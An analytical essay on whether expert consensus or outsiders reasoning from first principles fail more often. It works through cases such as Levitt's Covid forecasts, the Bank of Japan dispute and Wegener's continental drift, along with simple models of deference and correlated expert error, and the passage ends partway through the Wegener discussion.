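# Expert Consensus and Outsider First-Principles Analysis: Which Fails More Often, and How to Test It

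## What the question asks

When most specialists in a subject agree on an answer and an outsider rejects it, which side is wrong more often? Philosophers have argued about how much weight each side deserves, and psychologists, statisticians and historians have collected records that bear on how often each has been right. Most popular discussion relies on a few famous cases. More systematic evidence exists, but it is scattered, and much of it measures something slightly different from how often each side is wrong.

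A dispute from the Covid-19 pandemic shows the difficulties. Michael Levitt, a Stanford scientist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was outside his expertise when he began to comment on the virus. In March 2020 he told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that he would be surprised if the country saw ten deaths. In July he wrote on Twitter that the American epidemic would be over in four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. The official US toll later reached 1.1 million, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt* (2023).

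Levitt regrets the July forecast but not his opposition to the epidemiologists. He told the magazine that his view would prove closer to the truth than that of Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College London epidemiologist linked with a figure of 2.2 million American deaths. That comparison is weak because Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, estimated 2.2 million deaths for a scenario they called unlikely, with no control measures and no change in how people behaved. Governments did impose controls, so the actual toll is not a test of that estimate.

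A survey gives a better idea of what the field expected. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling thirteen times between February and May 2020. Five of the surveys asked for US deaths by the end of the year, and the pooled forecasts ranged from 150,000 to more than 250,000. The reported count on 31 December was 336,802, so the specialists' forecasts were too low and Levitt's was much too low. To decide who failed, or who failed worse, we need to define failure.

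### The parties

*Expert consensus* is the answer that a large majority of people with recognised training and current work in a field would give, ideally measured by survey. Whoever runs the survey has to decide who counts as an expert. McAndrew and Reich included researchers who had spent a substantial part of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease. They approached 72 such people and 41 contributed, with fewer than 19 taking part in an average week, so even a survey measures consensus only among those who reply.

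In some fields, experts have no consensus view to measure. The Slate Star Codex post *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* describes a claim, made around 2007, that no legitimate AI expert was seriously worried about the risks of AI. This was mostly true, but hardly any of those experts had concluded that the risk was small either, as they worked on other things. An outsider who raised the alarm then was not contradicting a consensus, so it would be a mistake to count the episode as a consensus failure.

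An *outsider* is someone without recognised training or a working record in a field. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, sets a stricter test, under which experts have both enough of the relevant evidence to answer their field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret it. He also notes that many questions belong to several fields. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers, for example, all study the extinction that ended the Cretaceous. Levitt is a borderline case because forecasting an epidemic partly involves fitting curves to counts, which a computational scientist knows how to do. He also became less of an outsider with time, and by 2023 he and his Stanford colleague John Ioannidis had had eight joint papers accepted within a year. It is sensible to classify people by their position when they made the claim, and Levitt was an outsider in March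 2020.

A *contrarian* is anyone, expert or outsider, whose stated view contradicts the consensus. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in 2022, describes himself as a contrarian within his own profession. He opposes federal deposit insurance and denies that the US housing market was in a bubble in 2006. If he is right, that counts against the consensus of economists, but because he is an insider, it doesn't support people who reason about economics without training in it.

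*First-principles analysis* means deriving a conclusion from basic facts and mechanisms, without relying on the field's opinion or on past frequencies. For example, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from physical principles and defended the result for more than fifty years against nearly every geologist, according to England, Molnar and Richter's *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*. By the end of the nineteenth century his upper limit was 20 or 30 million years. *The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century* reports that radioactive dating later gave a few billion. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* traces the error to a wrong premise about how heat moves inside the planet, not to his ignorance of radioactivity, which many people blame.

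Levitt fits this label less well. He compared death curves across countries with different degrees of lockdown and saw the virus slowing sooner than it should if everyone were susceptible. He therefore suspected some prior immunity and concluded that an epidemic would run out of people to infect once 15 percent had caught it, as Times Higher Education's *Nobelists scientists circled wagons over coronavirus threat* reported. He set the field's opinion aside, as the definition requires, but he extrapolated from observed patterns at least as much as he reasoned from mechanisms.

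Much of the available data concerns another group, *generalist forecasters*, who are practised in giving probabilities on many subjects without special training in them. A *superforecaster* is a generalist selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* mentions one from the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament on world events. She was a pharmacist who said she knew little about international affairs. These forecasters can use expert opinion and can start from the *base rate*, which is how often something happens in the whole class of similar cases. Their successes are therefore weak evidence about people who ignore both.

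### Three rates

Discussions of experts and outsiders tend to confuse three different rates: how often consensus claims are wrong, how often outsiders' claims are wrong, and how often the outsider is right when the two disagree. To separate them, suppose that the experts in some field and one outsider answer the same 1,000 yes-no questions, and that all the correct answers later become known.

| | Outsider right | Outsider wrong |
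|---|---|---|
| **Experts right** | 870 | 80 |
| **Experts wrong** | 20 | 30 |

The experts are wrong on 50 questions, or 5 percent, and the outsider is wrong on 110, or 11 percent. The two disagree on only 100 questions, and the outsider is right on 20 of those. Most of the outsider's good record comes from agreeing with the experts. Because anyone can do well by repeating what the specialists believe, Slate Star Codex proposes scoring people only on their departures from consensus.

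A *contested question* is one on which the consensus and a given outsider give clearly different answers. If it is a yes-no question and both answers are unqualified, exactly one of them is right, so the two sides' failure rates on such questions add up to 100 percent. If the outsider fails on 80 percent, for example, the experts fail on 20 percent. The comparison therefore depends only on the share of disputes the outsider wins, and the outsider does better only if that share is above one half. If a writer reports that outsiders fail on 90 percent of contested yes-no questions and experts on 30 percent, the figures must come from different sets of questions.

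The rates are connected. Write *e* for the experts' overall failure rate, *o* for the outsider's, *d* for the share of questions on which they disagree and *w* for the share of those disputes that the outsider wins. Questions that both get wrong add the same amount to *e* and *o*, so they cancel in the difference:

*o* − *e* = *d*(1 − 2*w*)

In the example, 0.06 = 0.10 × (1 − 0.40). The outsider can win only where the experts are wrong, so *w* cannot exceed *e*/*d*. If the experts err on 5 percent of questions, an outsider who disputes half of their beliefs can win at most one dispute in ten, while one who disputes only 5 percent could in principle win every time. A low rate of consensus failure therefore means that indiscriminate dissenters will usually lose, but it does not determine how selective ones would do. Famous victories cannot settle this either, because of a *selection effect*,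 a distortion that arises when the cases we see are not a fair sample of all cases.

A person facing a disagreement needs to know *w*. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that when an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence in your answer should equal the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in a disagreement of that kind. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. However often they disagree, comparing verdicts gives neither friend evidence of being the better judge. Likewise, a contrarian gains no such evidence by counting the experts' errors according to his own judgment. Estimating *w* requires outcomes determined independently of both parties.

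### Where one number is not enough

The sum to 100 percent depends on flat, opposite answers, and people often give something else.

Experts and outsiders may give probabilities. Slate Star Codex imagines that Alice puts a 90 percent chance on the collapse of the Greek economy and Bob puts 80 percent on it. If the economy collapses, neither was wrong in any useful sense. If Bob had said 10 percent, they would plainly disagree, but a single outcome would still not refute either of them. A contrarian's unqualified statement may also represent a much weaker belief. Sumner suggests giving some weight *f* to one's own view and 1 − *f* to the consensus, yet he publishes his own view without the discount because he assumes that intelligent readers will make the adjustment.

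Two tools deal with probabilities. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

- A forecaster gives 80 percent to each of 100 claims, and 80 come true: she is well calibrated.
- Only 60 come true: she is overconfident.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better:

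- She says 80 percent and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- She says 80 percent and it does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Under the Brier score, always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong scores 1. If the Greek economy collapses, Alice scores 0.01 and the first Bob 0.04. Both are good scores, but small gaps between two people mean little until they have answered many questions. The Brier score also mixes calibration with skill at telling likely events from unlikely ones. McAndrew and Reich used a harsher rule, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the true outcome, so someone who gave that outcome no chance scores minus infinity.

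Outsiders may also disagree with one another. Suppose ten outsiders reject the consensus in each of 100 disputes, each with a different theory. The consensus is wrong in 30 disputes, and in each of those exactly one outsider is right. The average outsider is then right in 3 of the 100 disputes. The experts fail 30 percent of the time and the outsiders 97 percent, for a total of 127 percent. Evidence that a field is often wrong therefore does not show that any particular critic of it is right.

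Finally, both sides may be wrong about a quantity, as in the spring and summer of 2020. Levitt's ceiling of 170,000 deaths was about half the year-end count. The specialists' pooled forecasts fell between about 26 and 55 percent short, so their central estimates were not always closer than his, though he spoke in July, with months more data. The two sides differed more in how much uncertainty they expressed. The specialists' ranges contained the final count in all five surveys, and on 30 March they gave a 46 percent chance to more than 250,000 deaths, a toll that Levitt's statement ruled out.

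A bet can turn a quantity into a yes-no question. In Econlib's *My Bet on Covid-19 and Why I Might Lose*, the writer bet a co-author, Charles Hooper, $40 at even odds that deaths clearly attributable to the disease would pass 100,000 in the United States by the end of the year. Hooper's optimism drew on an article about Levitt. The result depends on where they set the threshold, since Levitt's own July forecast implies a definite answer at 170,000 but not at 100,000. The wording also matters, because Levitt maintains that many people whose deaths were attributed to Covid would have died anyway.

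### What counts as failure

In the plainest sense, a claim fails when it is false. Experts can still make false claims. Ballantyne's example is Newton, who was an expert on the physics of his day, though many of his views were mistaken.

Nobody has direct access to the truth, so researchers often count *reversals*, cases in which a later and better test shows that an accepted claim or practice was wrong. This count misses false claims that no one has retested, and it includes any true claims that a faulty retest has overturned.

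A forecast can also fail by being badly calibrated. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* examines the March 2020 round of the same specialist surveys. The specialists' 80 percent interval for reported US cases by 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, and the count was 33,404. For 29 March the interval was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061. Two related misses from one survey are weak evidence of poor calibration. McAndrew and Reich studied week-ahead forecasts with wider 90 percent intervals. They found that the reported number fell inside the interval in all thirteen weeks, although the early central forecasts were about half the true figure.

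Harmful advice is a separate kind of failure because advice depends on trade-offs and values as well as facts. A false belief can be harmless, and an accurate forecast can accompany a bad policy. Harmful advice is also the hardest kind of failure to score. Allen (2025) reports in *The COVID 'Contrarians' Are in Power* that critics of the American response were taking government posts while people still disagreed about which measures had worked.

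Whichever sense one picks, a test should score claims rather than people. Slate Star Codex judged that Gary Taubes, a journalist who attacked official dietary advice, was largely wrong that low-carbohydrate diets would solve obesity. But mainstream nutrition science has since moved toward his views on dietary cholesterol, fat and sugar. He counts as a vindicated or a failed outsider depending on which claim is scored. Because scorers already know the outcome, they also have to guard against *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was.

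### The field's view and its public image

Some specialist researchers seem to have accepted Taubes's better ideas before he published them. Slate Star Codex describes a pyramid with specialists at the top, followed by other researchers in the broader field, the officials and committees who write guidelines, journalists and practitioners, and the public. People at different levels can hold different beliefs for years. An outsider who contradicts the guidelines may therefore agree with the specialists, and a person who follows the guidelines is exposed to errors by both specialists and officials. Any count of expert failures has to specify which level it covers.

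The supposed 1970s consensus on global cooling shows how far apart the levels can be. Later writers have used it as proof that climate scientists have reversed their view. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, searched the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 for papers bearing on the climate of the coming decades. They found 7 that pointed to cooling, 20 that were neutral and 44 that pointed to warming. The cooling papers received only 12 percent of the citations. A 1977 survey of 24 eminent climatologists, taken after a severe winter, leaned towards slight warming.

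The story had a basis. Temperature records showed a cooling trend since the 1940s, and a run of cold winters gave reporters an occasion to write about it. In 1975, *Newsweek* wrote of an "almost unanimous" view that the trend would cut farm output for the rest of the century. The article named four scientists, none of whom offered a projection.

Counting papers doesn't show how many scientists held each view, and 44 out of 71 papers is a majority of about 62 percent, so it would be a stretch to say that the field had already reached a consensus on warming. It had certainly not reached one on cooling. Anyone who mistakes the magazine's account for the field's opinion will record an expert failure that never happened.

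## Arguments for deferring to experts and for judging alone

Arguments about deference depend mostly on *w*, the share of disputes an outsider wins, and on whether anyone can predict which ones. In 2017 Gregory Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky published opposing answers, and both stated their premises clearly enough to check.

### The case for deference

*Epistemic modesty* is the view that people should believe what an idealised body of experts would believe, even if they would reach a different conclusion themselves. Lewis, a former doctor then working on the risk of biological catastrophes, defended a strong form of it, in which people should almost always give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally competent person. He was addressing the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to help others, and thought many of them were too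 quick to overrule specialists.

He begins with two *epistemic peers*, people who are equally likely to be right on the question. Adam and Beatrice look at a tree and share everything they know, but Adam gives a probability of 0.8 that it is an oak and Beatrice gives 0.4. Oliver, a bystander who knows only that they are peers, should say 0.6. If the tree is an oak, Adam's Brier score is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver's is 0.16 (lower is better). If it is not, they average 0.40 and Oliver scores 0.36. Oliver beats their average by 0.04 either way, and because Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges, he will do better than either of them over thousands of trees.

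Adam should therefore say 0.6 too, because having come up with the 0.8 himself gives him no evidence about the tree. He would not be throwing away his reasons, such as the shape of the leaves, because they have already gone into his 0.8. If he leans towards it again, he counts them twice.

Lewis then considers groups of peers. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of ten peers has about a third of one person's error and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Specialists also know more than their critics and have spent longer on the question. Lewis compares a layperson's judgment to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock, since someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing from the sundial.

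His working rule is to find the people best placed to answer the question and believe them if they agree. If they disagree, one should not be very confident in any answer. This applies even to someone who has studied macroeconomics for a few months and sided with one school, because economists in the other schools have studied it for years and one more amateur's view hardly changes the balance of opinion.

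Lewis also answers the usual excuses for making an exception. A poll of 38 American economists found them about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would hurt employment among low-skilled workers, though all of them presumably know the introductory argument that can make job losses seem obvious to someone who has taken one course. Lewis asks critics who say that ideology biases economists, "How are you better?" The same ideologies affect amateurs, who lack the professionals' other advantages. A critic who thinks he has evidence the experts have missed can show it to them and see whether they change their minds.

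These arguments leave open the empirical question of whether outsiders can reliably tell when to overrule experts. Lewis later wrote that outsiders have a licence to do so only if there are a fair number of cases in which a sensible outsider would do better than the experts, and outsiders can reliably recognise those cases. A list of expert mistakes supports only the first condition. To support the second, a contrarian has to win more than half of the disputes he chooses to enter. Lewis thought that even the contrarians with the best reputations fell short of this, and compared them to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still fail more often than not. He gave no tally, so his impression would need to be checked.

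Lewis admits to some difficulties with strong modesty. Few epistemologists accept it, so a modest person should apparently abandon it. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule and concedes that the exemption is inelegant. A more practical problem is that even someone who always defers has to judge for himself who the experts are, and he can get that wrong. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because religious people are drawn to the subject. In a public discussion with Oliver Habryka, who designs online discussion platforms, Lewis acknowledged that people can adjust their list of experts until it gives the answer they wanted (Lewis and Habryka, 2018). Habryka added that someone who has studied a narrow question more than anyone else should at some point stop deferring on it.

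### Common sense as a starting point

The philosopher Nick Beckstead had proposed a milder rule in *Common sense as a prior*, which recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they were trying to be accurate and had your evidence. He calls their shared way of reasoning "elite common sense" and uses it as a *prior*, the probability you start from before weighing your own evidence. He suggests choosing people by signs that many others would accept, such as academic or business success, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. His rough guide is the top tenth of graduates of Ivy League or equivalent universities. Such people would normally defer to specialists on physics or medicine, but only partly to economists and less to philosophers.

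Beckstead allows more dissent than Lewis does. You may reject the prevailing opinion if you think the people who hold it would change their minds after seeing your evidence. But the dissenter judges what they would think, and will tend to imagine them agreeing. To guard against this, Beckstead suggests actually trying to persuade them. Persuading them counts for more than winning the argument, since a clever creationist could beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, and the student should hardly change his mind.

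A bet would make the safeguard stricter, and Lewis relays a design for one. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. If the expert moves substantially towards it, the sceptic pays the fee; otherwise the contrarian does. The bet tests whether an argument persuades experts, which is a good stand-in for whether it is true only if experts respond well to good arguments.

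Beckstead thinks his framework is weakest when ignoring common sense could bring a large gain, would risk little, and would soon show results. In those cases a person can try the idea.

### Predicting failure from incentives

Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence and decision theory, rejects modesty. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that the trust a field or institution deserves depends on who gains from the right answer. His first example is the price of a heavily traded share. Firms pay clever people large sums to find errors in it, results come back quickly, and anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading, which also corrects the price. So an amateur who thinks he has found an error should doubt himself first.

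Central banks face no comparable discipline. Their governors receive no bonus when the economy improves. An outsider who sees that their policy is bad cannot correct it, and cannot profit from this knowledge because investors have noticed too and share prices already reflect it. A mistake can therefore last for years even when many people know about it. Yudkowsky concludes that in such conditions, an institution's confidence in its own policy is weak evidence that the policy is right, and a good argument against the policy can be enough to show that it is wrong.

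The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts most of this. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he writes that a random blogger could plausibly be right about the Bank of Japan, but not about IBM's shares being mispriced. But he doubts that bad incentives explain most failures. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he found one person who could have solved the problem without losing anything and chose not to. If that is typical, studying incentives will not reveal where most failures are.

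A theory based on incentives may also predict too much failure. Japan's central bankers are hardly the only ones who get no bonus for growth, so the lack of one cannot explain why one central bank errs and another does not. Yudkowsky concedes something close to this when he writes that it would have been no great surprise to find the Bank of Japan either competent or incompetent. His theory gives outsiders a reason to trust an institution less, but they still need to judge the economics correctly to conclude that the institution is wrong.

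Yudkowsky makes that task easier by letting the outsider rely on other experts. He thinks picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution to a healthy field. Lewis would also look for the better-placed experts, which narrows their disagreement. When the experts on each side look equally qualified, Lewis would suspend judgment, while Yudkowsky would read the arguments and choose.

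### The Bank of Japan

*Inadequate Equilibria* opens with an example of the choice between deferring to experts and judging alone. Yudkowsky had claimed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend objected that the slump had other possible causes, such as an ageing and shrinking population, and that Yudkowsky was outside his field. Yudkowsky had taken his criticism of the bank from economists who blogged, such as Scott Sumner, because he had seen them make correct predictions and could follow their logic. Less than a month later, the bank, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for price changes) then grew by 2.3 percent after a downward trend. He took this as proof that a lack of money had been holding the economy back.

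In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) checked the official figures and found that Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, and he saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda arrived and no large effect on unemployment. The Bank of Japan was aiming for 2 percent inflation, but prices did not begin a sustained rise until 2022.

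The bank's deputy governor has since given an account that fits Barnett's figures. According to Himino (2025), in *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, real GDP had grown steadily since 2004 apart from temporary falls during the financial crisis and the pandemic. The mistake may have come from nominal GDP, which includes price changes and rose by only 4 percent in total between 2000 and 2019, according to Ueda (2024), in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*. Someone who looked at that series would have seen almost no growth.

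Sumner replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. He pointed out that Japanese share prices had responded as if the policy was working, that unemployment had fallen well below its level in the mid-2000s boom, and that a slowdown in the working-age population had been lowering the growth trend. But he thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive. Other readers argued that the test had never taken place because the bank failed to raise inflation. Barnett answered that if tight money had been costing trillions, even a partial loosening should have had a noticeable effect. He did not think the bank had been wrong to print more money.

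The size of the effect remains uncertain. A Bank of Japan staff study, reported by The Japan Times (2024), found that the stimulus raised the level of GDP by as much as 1.8 percent on average between April 2013 and early 2024, and inflation by as much as 0.7 percentage points. Japan's economy was worth roughly 5 trillion dollars in 2013, so 1.8 percent is about 90 billion dollars a year, or around 1 trillion over eleven years. But the bank's researchers have tended to judge its policy favourably, and other researchers found little effect on the real economy beyond higher share prices. Still, a more forceful programme might have achieved more.

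Yudkowsky was probably right that the policy was too tight, but he seems to have exaggerated its cost, and he was wrong that events had confirmed his view in the way he described. The last mistake is the most relevant to judging alone, because he was assessing his own prediction and relied on a trend he could have corrected by checking official data.

The case also does not help decide between Yudkowsky's theory and Lewis's. Nobel laureates and Ben Bernanke, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, had criticised the bank, and earlier Japanese governments had pressed it to create more money. Yudkowsky disagreed with a committee of officials but agreed with many eminent specialists, so this was not a case of an outsider beating an expert consensus. Lewis said he would have reached the same verdict without understanding the economics, simply because economists with good records opposed a discredited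 institution.

Yudkowsky's other main anecdote concerns his wife's severe winter depression. A standard lightbox had failed, so he hung 130 LED bulbs around their home for about 600 dollars, and her symptoms mostly disappeared. Beckstead's framework leaves room for this sort of cheap, quick experiment. The result is weak evidence for the treatment because it comes from one patient with no comparison group, and no body of experts had rejected the idea. Yudkowsky calls both anecdotes cherry-picked, and he also reports failures, including his earlier support for Gary Taubes's theory of obesity. Apart from his forecasts about technology, which need separate scoring, the book does not contain the record of wins that Lewis asked for.

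### How many opinions are in a consensus?

Lewis's argument from numbers assumes that people make independent errors, which averaging removes. Specialists in one field often read the same textbooks, use the same data and accept the same assumptions, so they may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared error. For example, the pooled forecast of American Covid deaths from the specialists surveyed in 2020 was too low in all five rounds.

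Suppose *n* experts are equally noisy, each with an error variance of *s*², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average is

*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

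*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 experts and *r* = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding people soon stops helping, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **0.1** | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| **0.3** | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| **0.6** | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Averaging the estimates of a hundred experts would cut the typical error to a tenth of one person's if their errors were independent, but only to a little over half if the errors were correlated at *r* = 0.3. The 0.3 is an illustration, and the value for a real field has to come from data on its members' past errors.

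This is a reason to give an outsider's opinion more weight, provided that his errors are independent of the experts'. If his typical error is the same size as a single expert's, the most accurate weighted average of his opinion and those of the 100 experts gives him a weight of 1/(1 + 3.3), or about 23 percent, compared with 1 percent if everyone counted equally. If his typical error is twice an expert's, his weight falls to about 7 percent. Even the more accurate of these two outsiders should end up much closer to the consensus than to his own first answer.

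Most outsiders do not meet the condition. Someone who learns a subject from its textbooks and review articles takes on the specialists' shared errors and adds new ones. At best, this person is in effect a 101st expert, who raises the value of the group by less than 0.01 of an opinion. Outsiders can also share errors with one another. Yudkowsky's view of Japan came largely from blogging economists, so it added little to what they had already said, and a thousand readers convinced by the same blogs would have added little more.

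Deference makes opinions less independent. Suppose Adam announces 0.8. Beatrice thinks 0.4, but she follows Lewis's advice and announces 0.6. Charlie also thinks 0.4, averages this with the two figures he has heard, and announces 0.6. The average of the three original judgments is 0.53, but an observer who averages the announced figures gets 0.67, because Adam's opinion has been counted several times. As more people do this, they can reach a confident consensus on very little evidence. Habryka's main practical worry about modesty was this kind of *information cascade*, in which each person copies people who were themselves copying.

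Lewis proposes that people keep two probabilities, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes everyone else's views into account. They should usually publish the first, so that others can combine independent judgments, and act on the second. This also answers the objection that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred, since researchers can pursue ideas they think are probably wrong. A survey that asks experts only for the second probability may count the same few judgments many times.

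### Experts who leave their field

Some of the most prominent contrarians are experts in one field who pass judgment on questions in another where they lack expertise. Ballantyne calls them epistemic trespassers. Levitt, writing about Covid, is a recent example. Trespassers are easy to mistake for authorities because they have real achievements in their own field, and they may make the same mistake about themselves. Competence in a subject includes knowing which errors are common in it, so a newcomer can be badly wrong without noticing.

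A trespasser, someone who judges questions outside his own field, may argue that the evidence he has not read would not change his mind, or that his existing skills carry over. Both claims can be true, but he needs to know a good deal about the new field to tell whether they are, and learning that much makes him less of a trespasser. Ballantyne concludes that people should be more modest about their opinions outside their own subject.

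Experts in a field can also collectively judge questions outside their expertise. Lewis gives the example of whether space travel was possible, a question people might have put to astronomers. Astronomers agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build an engine to produce it. It would be a mistake for a historian to count their doubts as a failure of expert consensus, because they were not experts on that question.

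Lewis and Habryka disagree about how far skills carry over. Habryka suspects that a few general habits, such as quantifying one's beliefs and reasoning carefully from them, are useful almost everywhere. On a question about cold fusion, he would probably trust a superforecaster who had worked on it for a week over the average physics doctoral student. Lewis replied that strong chess players are not necessarily strong at Go or poker, and that training people to avoid cognitive biases had not, as far as he knew, improved their performance at work. Forecasting tournaments are directly relevant to this disagreement.

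### What would refute each view

Each of these positions implies something about disputes whose outcomes later become known.

| Position | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong modesty** | Every group of contrarians chosen in advance loses most of its disputes. | Some group chosen in advance keeps winning more than half. |
| **Elite common sense** | Capable people who study a contrarian's evidence move towards him more often when he is right. | They move just as often when he is wrong. |
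| **Failure from incentives** | Outsiders win a larger share of disputes where nobody gains from the right answer. | Their share is the same whatever the incentives. |
| **Correlated errors** | A hundred experts are little better than ten, and outsiders with separate sources improve the average. | Accuracy keeps rising with the square root of the number of experts. |
| **Trespassing** | Eminent people outside their field do no better there than other educated people. | They do about as well as the field's own specialists. |

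The incentive theory needs the most careful testing, because a critic who knows that an institution failed can nearly always find a bad incentive to explain it. Raters would have to grade the incentives before anyone knew the outcomes, and without being told which side the theory's supporters favoured.

The result could also partly support both sides. Suppose outsiders win 5 percent of disputes with liquid markets and 30 percent of disputes with institutions that nobody rewards for accuracy. Yudkowsky would be right that incentives predict where experts fail, and Lewis would be right that someone who always sided with the outsider would usually be wrong. An outsider's 30 percent chance could still justify a cheap trial or further research, as it would for the venture capitalists in Lewis's comparison.

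## Lists of vindicated outsiders and the failures they leave out

Estimating how often outsiders win their disputes requires counting the losers as well as the winners, but popular writing mostly covers the winners. People who promote rejected ideas, from alternative medicine to intelligent design, often compare themselves with Galileo or the nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, which the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2017) calls the Galileo gambit. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008) points out that even if the establishment sometimes ridicules people with great ideas, it doesn't follow that the people it ridicules have great ideas. Lists of winners also often get the winners' stories wrong.

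### Checking one list

In 2017 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, checked the first ten entries on a widely shared list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly mocked them before they were proved right. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, he gave each entry one point if the story held up and half a point if it partly did.

| Entry | What Alexander found | Points |
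|---|---|---|
| **Arrhenius**, charged particles in solutions | His examiners doubted his thesis, but leading chemists competed to work with him. | 0 |
| **Alfvén**, plasma physics in space | Astronomers ignored his ideas for thirty years. | 1 |
| **Baird**, television | He found no sign that the first audience mocked it; one witness recalled amazement. | 0 |
| **Bakker**, warm-blooded dinosaurs | He learned the idea from his professor at Yale. | 0 |
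| **Bardeen and Brattain**, the transistor | The list's author had withdrawn the main anecdote. | 0 |
| **Bretz**, a vast ancient flood in Washington State | Geologists scorned him for decades. | 1 |
| **Chandrasekhar**, collapsing stars | Arthur Eddington attacked him, but other leading physicists quietly supported him. | ½ |
| **Chladni**, meteorites | Most critics came round within about ten years. | ½ |
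| **Crick and Watson**, DNA | Their superiors told them to stop because of academic politics; nobody ridiculed them. | 0 |
| **Doppler**, the shift in waves from moving sources | Another scientist confirmed the effect three years after he proposed it. | 0 |

The total is 3 out of 10, which Alexander rounded to a third. Most of the others faced only brief doubt, kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or belonged to a large minority. Most were also trained scientists working in or near the field they changed. Alexander estimated that recognition took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

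The list is alphabetical, so its first ten names are probably a fair sample, but a small one. A score of 3 out of 10 would be unsurprising if the true share for the whole list were anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The scores are also one reader's judgment. At Slate Star Codex, one commenter argued that Chandrasekhar deserved no credit, and another pointed out that Alfvén was right about plasma but also championed a theory of the universe that later measurements contradict.

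The list's author, Bill Beatty, wrote a response to the audit, and Alexander's essay links to it and to Alexander's own reply. Beatty had already corrected one entry, which said that Bardeen and Brattain hid their transistor experiment from their boss on a wheeled cart. He had realised that the story was about a different Bell Labs project, on purifying silicon.

Alexander's audit is better evidence against stories of persecution than against the claim that experts make mistakes. If most scholars dismissed reports of meteorites and then accepted them ten years after Chladni's book, they were still wrong for those ten years, and Chladni still won the dispute. Quick acceptance limits the harm from a mistake, but the mistake still counts as an expert error.

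### Three famous cases

Alfred Wegener is probably the strongest case on these lists. In January 1912 he proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since drifted apart. He was 31, with a doctorate in astronomy and a respected textbook on the atmosphere, and he had been reading geology seriously for about four months. Writers describe him differently depending on the point they want to make. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* presents him as an outsider whose notoriety kept him from a chair at any German university. The physicist James Trefil, who defends the scientists of the time, calls him one of the leaders of German science. He was an established scientist but new to geology, which makes him a trespasser in Ballantyne's sense.

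Wegener had good evidence. Coastlines, rock formations and fossils matched across the Atlantic, and ancient glaciers had left traces that the present arrangement of continents could not explain. Geologists attributed the matching fossils to land bridges that had since sunk, but Wegener pointed out that continents are lighter than the material beneath them and so cannot sink into it. However, he also thought that Greenland was moving away from Europe at about two metres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast, and the measurements he cited had errors larger than the movement he inferred. He suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation pushed the continents along, though these forces are far too weak. Discover's *Continental Drift* concedes that many of the criticisms experts made at a 1926 conference in New York were valid.

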